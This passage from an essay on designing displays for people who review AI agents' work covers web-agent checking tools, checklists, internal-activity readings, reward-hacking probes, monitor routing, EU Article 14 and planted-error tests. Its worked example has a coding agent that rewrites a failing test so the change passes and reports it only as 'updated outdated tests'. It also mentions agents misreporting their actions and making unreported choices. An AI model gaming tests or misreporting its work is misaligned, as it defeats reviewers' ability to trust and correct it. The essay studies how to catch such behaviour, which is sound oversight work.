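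With more aids, the value of each depends on which others are already present. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the Shapley value, which averages an aid's contribution over every possible order of adding the aids. For the ideal reasoner, evidence contributes 15 points if added first and 14 if added second, for an average of 14.5. The score averages 5.5, and the two averages sum to the full 20-point gain.

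An average like this can hide an interaction. In the earlier two-coin example, each coin is worth nothing alone and the pair is worth 1/4, so each coin gets a Shapley value of 1/8. Someone who saw only the Shapley values might expect one coin to be half as useful as two. When there are only a few aids, the separate values in the table are more informative.

Guo and colleagues also divide an explanation's value into the part it has by itself and the part that depends on the features of the case. In one of their analyses, the features had a lot to add to people's decisions, but the explanations added little on their own.

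These calculations need many cases with known answers, because a flexible model that learns from too few will find patterns that don't hold for new cases. Guo and colleagues point out that treating the ideal reasoner's score as an upper limit assumes that the data include everything relevant that people know. An editor who remembers reading about the tram line last week has information that isn't in the claim, the score or the passage, and could exceed that limit.

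## Composing a display for people who oversee AI agents

Designers have just begun to create displays for people who oversee AI agents, so researchers have few to compare in experiments. Agents carry out many steps on their own, and one may visit several websites or edit a dozen files before anyone looks at the result. The reviewer then has to judge both the result and the steps that led to it, ideally in less time than it would take to do the task by hand.

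### Checking a web agent's finished work

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested HANSEL, a display for checking what a web agent has done. In one example, the user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applied the student filter and sorted by price correctly, but searched Highland Park, a different city. An ordinary link might not reveal the mistake, because it can open the website without the agent's search settings. HANSEL reopens live versions of the pages the agent relied on, with the same location, filters and scroll position, and highlights the important parts in red. A reviewer can spot the wrong location and correct it on the page.

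Zhang and colleagues checked 96 agent records by hand to see how much of each one a reviewer needs. The agents took 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages on average, but only a quarter of the steps and 42% of the pages mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out those pages, and it found about 182 of the 211. About 16% of the passages it highlighted were irrelevant or did not appear on the page.

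In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with a simpler display that showed the agent's answer and source links. Both displays included the full record of the agent's steps. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants had to submit the right one.

When participants got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the simpler display, a significant difference. They also reported less effort with HANSEL. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL (82.1%) and 42 of 56 without it (75.0%), which was not a significant difference (p = .29). A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from −8 to +22 percentage points, so the study is too small to show whether HANSEL made checking more accurate.

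### A checklist linked to the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and run code. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them worked out the right answer.

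The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 12 with text that linked to screenshots, and 15 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can present a sensible plan without showing a mistake in one of its steps.

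For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to highlighted parts of the full record. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant the result contradicted the requirement. New participants checked four answers with this display and four with the plain record.

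The published percentages and averages from the two experiments imply these counts:

| Display | Correct when the agent was right | Correct when the agent was wrong | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, links and record | 25 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 4.82 |
| HANSEL | 27 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 6.05 |
| Record only | 22 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 4.17 |
| Record with linked checklist | 24 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 4.60 |

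The linked checklist did not help people catch any more errors. Those who caught one took 230 seconds with the checklist instead of 271, but with 13 cases per display, this difference could be due to chance. People who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the checklist (4.8 compared with 3.6), though the interval for this effect only just excludes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. The researchers had placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Zhang and colleagues also saw some participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions without checking whether it had carried them out correctly.

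### Why agents are harder to review

The trivia questions, bird photographs and factual claims in earlier experiments fit on one screen, or nearly did. An agent's record is long, so a person or a program has to choose which parts to show, and the reviewer can't easily see what was left out. For example, the 29 pages that HANSEL missed would not appear as gaps on the screen.

The agent also writes much of its own record. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study ordered pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. If a reviewer checks an agent's summary against its log, both may therefore contain the same mistake. A record made by the browser or the operating system would be better evidence.

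Some mistakes are choices that the agent never reported, as it may when it interprets an ambiguous instruction or departs from a clear one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitoring systems can find such choices and point to evidence that lets the user check them. A separate monitor could list the agent's assumptions without relying on the agent to report them.

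Reviewers may also know less than the agent. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built a tool that helps food scientists check answers drawn from a database of linked facts about foods, chemicals and diseases. They found that users can't verify information that is missing from both the retrieved facts and their own knowledge. One Magentic-UI participant likewise complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. More explanation doesn't solve this problem unless it leads to something the reviewer can check.

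Serious errors are probably much rarer at work than in these experiments, where half the answers were wrong. A reviewer who has approved 300 sound results in a row may look less carefully at the next one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how repeated permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

One response is to involve people earlier. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested PISTA, an agent that records its decisions in spreadsheet cells and lets users step in as it works. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. They found errors that, according to the paper, a review at the end would have missed. The paper concludes that oversight needs active participation rather than better review afterwards. Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, because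 people delegate tasks to save attention and constant involvement defeats that purpose.

The right moment to ask for approval probably depends on whether the action can be undone. An agent should stop for approval before it sends a payment, but a reviewer can judge a draft after the agent has finished it. Some Magentic-UI participants wanted the agent to group its questions into a single interruption. It is unknown whether people who take part at every step would stay attentive for months.

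### Readings of the model's internal activity

A further possible aid is a description of what happened inside the model while it worked. Language models compute with long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation h into text, and another to turn the text back into numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

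‖h − reconstruction(text(h))‖²

If the second copy can rebuild the activation, the text must carry information about it. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But training does not directly reward the text for being true or even readable, and the descriptions sometimes contain false details. If a passage mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

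The descriptions are most useful as leads to investigate. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched for a cause and found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. An investigator has time for such a search, but a reviewer with five minutes would probably have to take the description at face value.

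In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is nonetheless putting more effort into such methods. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text translations of internal activity, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

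A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A coding agent might do this by rewriting a test that its program fails. The probes work in real time, so they could help select cases for human review.

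A monitor's reading can be useful for choosing which cases to review but unhelpful to show to reviewers. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 software changes contain a serious flaw, and that a monitor flags 90% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones. It flags 18 flawed changes and 499 sound ones, so reviewers have 517 changes to check instead of 10,000, and the monitor misses only two flawed changes. But if the screen shows a warning on each of the 517, more than 96% of the warnings are false alarms, and reviewers may soon ignore them.

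Reviewers would still miss some of the 18. If they caught 13 of every 24, as in the checklist study, they would stop about 10 of the original 20 flaws. This is only an illustration, because the flaws a monitor flags could be easier or harder to see than the errors in that study.

### A proposed display for approving a software change

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges customers twice when they press "Pay" again after a delay. The agent changes 14 files. Its fix ignores a second payment if the same customer paid the same amount within the last ten minutes.

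This stops the double charges, but a customer who buys a gift card and then another at the same price pays for only one. An existing test covered that case and required two charges. The agent changed it to require one, and wrote in its summary only that it "updated outdated tests". All the tests now pass. A second AI reviews the change, judges it ready to release and reports 94% confidence.

The proposal below is one reasonable starting point. No experiment has tested this combination, so nobody should assume that it helps.

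| Element | When the reviewer sees it | How far the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: changed code, original test results, assumptions | At once | Studies of factual claims and web agents, extrapolated to code |
| Verdict: "ready to release" | After a first judgement | A study of skin diagnosis, extrapolated to agents |
| Confidence score: 94% | Only used for routing | A study of factual claims, extrapolated to agents |
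| Explanation: the agent's summary | On request, after a first judgement | Harm found in several tasks, but the benefit of waiting is extrapolated |
| Internal-state reading | Only used for routing | Probes can detect some cheating, but the effect on reviewers is extrapolated |

The evidence comes first because it gave the best results in the closest comparisons. In Jain and colleagues' study, reviewers caught far more AI errors when they saw only search results and quotations than when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. For the payment change, the screen should start with the shop's request, the lines that handle payments, and the results of the original tests. It should show the altered gift-card test next to the old version, so that the reviewer can see that "two charges" was changed to "one charge".

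The agent alone should not choose the evidence for the first screen. A fixed rule can put every altered test and every change to payments or permissions there, which guards against omissions like those in HANSEL. Below this evidence, a separate monitoring system could list assumptions, such as "two equal payments within ten minutes are one purchase". Magentic-UI participants liked such lists, and some used them to find errors. A requirement should get a green tick only if an independent test confirms that it has been met. The rest of the record should be one click away, because some participants got lost without it.

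The reviewer then chooses "approve", "reject" or "unsure" and notes the main risk before seeing the second AI's verdict. In Xu and colleagues' skin-diagnosis experiment, wrong advice did more harm when people saw the AI's suggestion first. Lee and colleagues' tool also shows the evidence before the answer, but they tested it with only six researchers and no comparison group, so the test doesn't show how much the order matters. With a coding agent, hiding the verdict is only partly possible, because submitting a change implies that the agent thinks it is finished.

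Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the verdict won't be enough to prevent over-reliance. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment gave their own answers first, and wrong advice with explanations still swayed them. If a reviewer switches from "reject" to "approve" after seeing the verdict, the system could ask which piece of evidence changed their mind, though it is a guess that this would help.

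If low scores predict errors in the shop's own code, the confidence score can help decide which changes need a person, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system. Even then, a payment change with a score of 94% should still be reviewed, because the harm a mistake could do matters as well as its probability. The shop could send a person all payment changes, low-scoring changes elsewhere, and a random sample of the rest to find errors the score misses. Once a change reaches a reviewer, the score is of little further use, and a high one could discourage a careful look.

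The agent's summary can help a reviewer navigate 14 files, but it can also make a bad change seem reasonable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to sources made people miss more errors, while Warren and colleagues found no clear harm when explanations quoted evidence on the same screen. Each statement in the summary should therefore link to the code or test that supports it. For example, "updated outdated tests" would link to the gift-card test. Reviewers who can't understand the change without the summary should be able to open it earlier, and the system should record that they did.

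A reading of an agent's internal state might indicate that the agent was trying to get around a test. For now, the reading should trigger a review of the change but not appear on the reviewer's screen, since its details may be wrong. If a random sample of unflagged changes goes into the same queue, reviewers can't tell which changes were flagged, so the absence of a flag can't reassure them. A specialist who investigates the agent later could read the full text of the reading and check it against other evidence.

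With enough feedback on past decisions, an algorithm could eventually choose the display for each case, as in the quizbowl tournament.

### The case for showing everything

Withholding information can lead people to rely too little on the AI. On the uncertain sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence raised accuracy by about 6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 20 when it was wrong. At those rates, the fuller display would produce more correct decisions if the AI was right more than 77% of the time.

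Suppose a coding agent is right on 99% of 10,000 changes, and reviewers respond to the displays in the same way. With the fuller display, they would reject about 594 fewer sound changes but approve 20 more flawed ones. Showing only the evidence would be worthwhile if missing a flaw did at least 30 times as much harm as rejecting a sound change. That is plausible for payments, but not for the wording of a help page, where the shop might do better to show everything at once. The rates come from unusually difficult sentences, so the threshold for code could be quite different.

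HANSEL and the linked checklist both kept the full record and added to it, and neither lowered measured accuracy, which also suggests that adding information need not do harm. When Magentic-UI participants in the second study ranked the displays, they liked the full record least but on average considered it the best for checking an answer. They may have been mistaken, but they had a practical reason, since a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

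Accountability is another reason for full access. If the gift-card fault costs the shop money, someone will have to explain who approved the change and what they knew. A reviewer can't fairly be held responsible for a warning that the system hid. The shop should keep the complete record, including scores and internal readings, and log what the reviewer opened and when. Once reviewers have recorded a first judgement, they should be able to see all of it, even the items that the default screen uses only for routing. The first screen then doesn't have to show every item, though some reviewers may still open everything.

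### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people responsible to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
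- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

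Article 14 does not list the explanation types a display must contain. A display that shows evidence first could comply if it gives reviewers what they need to oversee the system effectively, and a display full of explanations could still fail if it doesn't. A provider would have a stronger case with test results than with a long list of features.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the Act. The Act requires only that people can stay aware of the bias, which is weaker than requiring that it be reduced. Warnings did not prevent over-reliance among the reviewers Jain and colleagues studied, so a warning label alone would be a poor way to meet the rule's purpose.

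These duties do not apply yet. They were postponed in 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* now gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk just because it edits payment software.

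### A rollout test with planted errors

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. The shop should therefore test the proposed display with its own reviewers and software before adopting it. Serious mistakes by the agent are rare and some may never be discovered, so the shop can't just wait for them to happen. Planting known errors solves part of this problem.

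Lee and colleagues planted errors in the preliminary study for their food-science tool. For example, they swapped the meanings of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases in the system's instructions, and sometimes matched a name to the wrong database entry. The number of visible errors varied from task to task, partly because the system chose some errors at random and generated its answers live. The setup was good enough for observing how people check answers, but measuring what share of errors they catch requires a fixed set of errors.

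The shop could proceed as follows:

1. Collect finished changes that several engineers have checked carefully, and plant one known flaw in some of them. Include altered tests, missing cases and excessive permissions, as well as real mistakes from the past.
2. Run the agent's summary, the second AI's verdict and the monitors on each flawed change, so that the aids are as misleading or helpful as they would be at work.
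3. Assign reviewers at random to the current display or the new one. To learn whether the verdict and explanation interact, use four versions that show neither, one or both alongside the evidence.
4. Record how many planted errors reviewers catch, how many sound changes they reject, how long they take, and how confident they are when they miss an error.
5. Decide in advance how large a loss on any of these measures would stop the rollout.

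Such a test needs far more decisions than the agent studies had. If reviewers catch 54% of errors now, detecting a rise to 64% with 80% power takes about 375 independent decisions on flawed changes per display. HANSEL's test had 28. A smaller organization could still find out whether the new display is much worse, but not whether it is slightly better.

The first round should run outside the normal workflow, where nothing can reach customers. Flaws will be much more common there than in ordinary work, and reviewers will expect them. A second round could therefore mix a few planted errors into the ordinary queue, perhaps one in every 50 changes, with a technical block that stops them from going live. Reviewers should know that the shop does this, but not which changes are affected, and after each decision they should learn whether the change contained a planted error. The feedback would also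 give them practice at finding flaws they rarely see otherwise.

Planted errors test only for flaws that someone thought to plant, and an agent that knows more than the shop's engineers may make mistakes that none of them would think of or recognise. The shop should add each real error it discovers to the test set and, as Jain and colleagues' results suggest, repeat the test when the agent changes or reviewers gain experience. If reviewers keep missing the same kind of flaw whichever display they use, an automatic test for that flaw will probably help more than another explanation.
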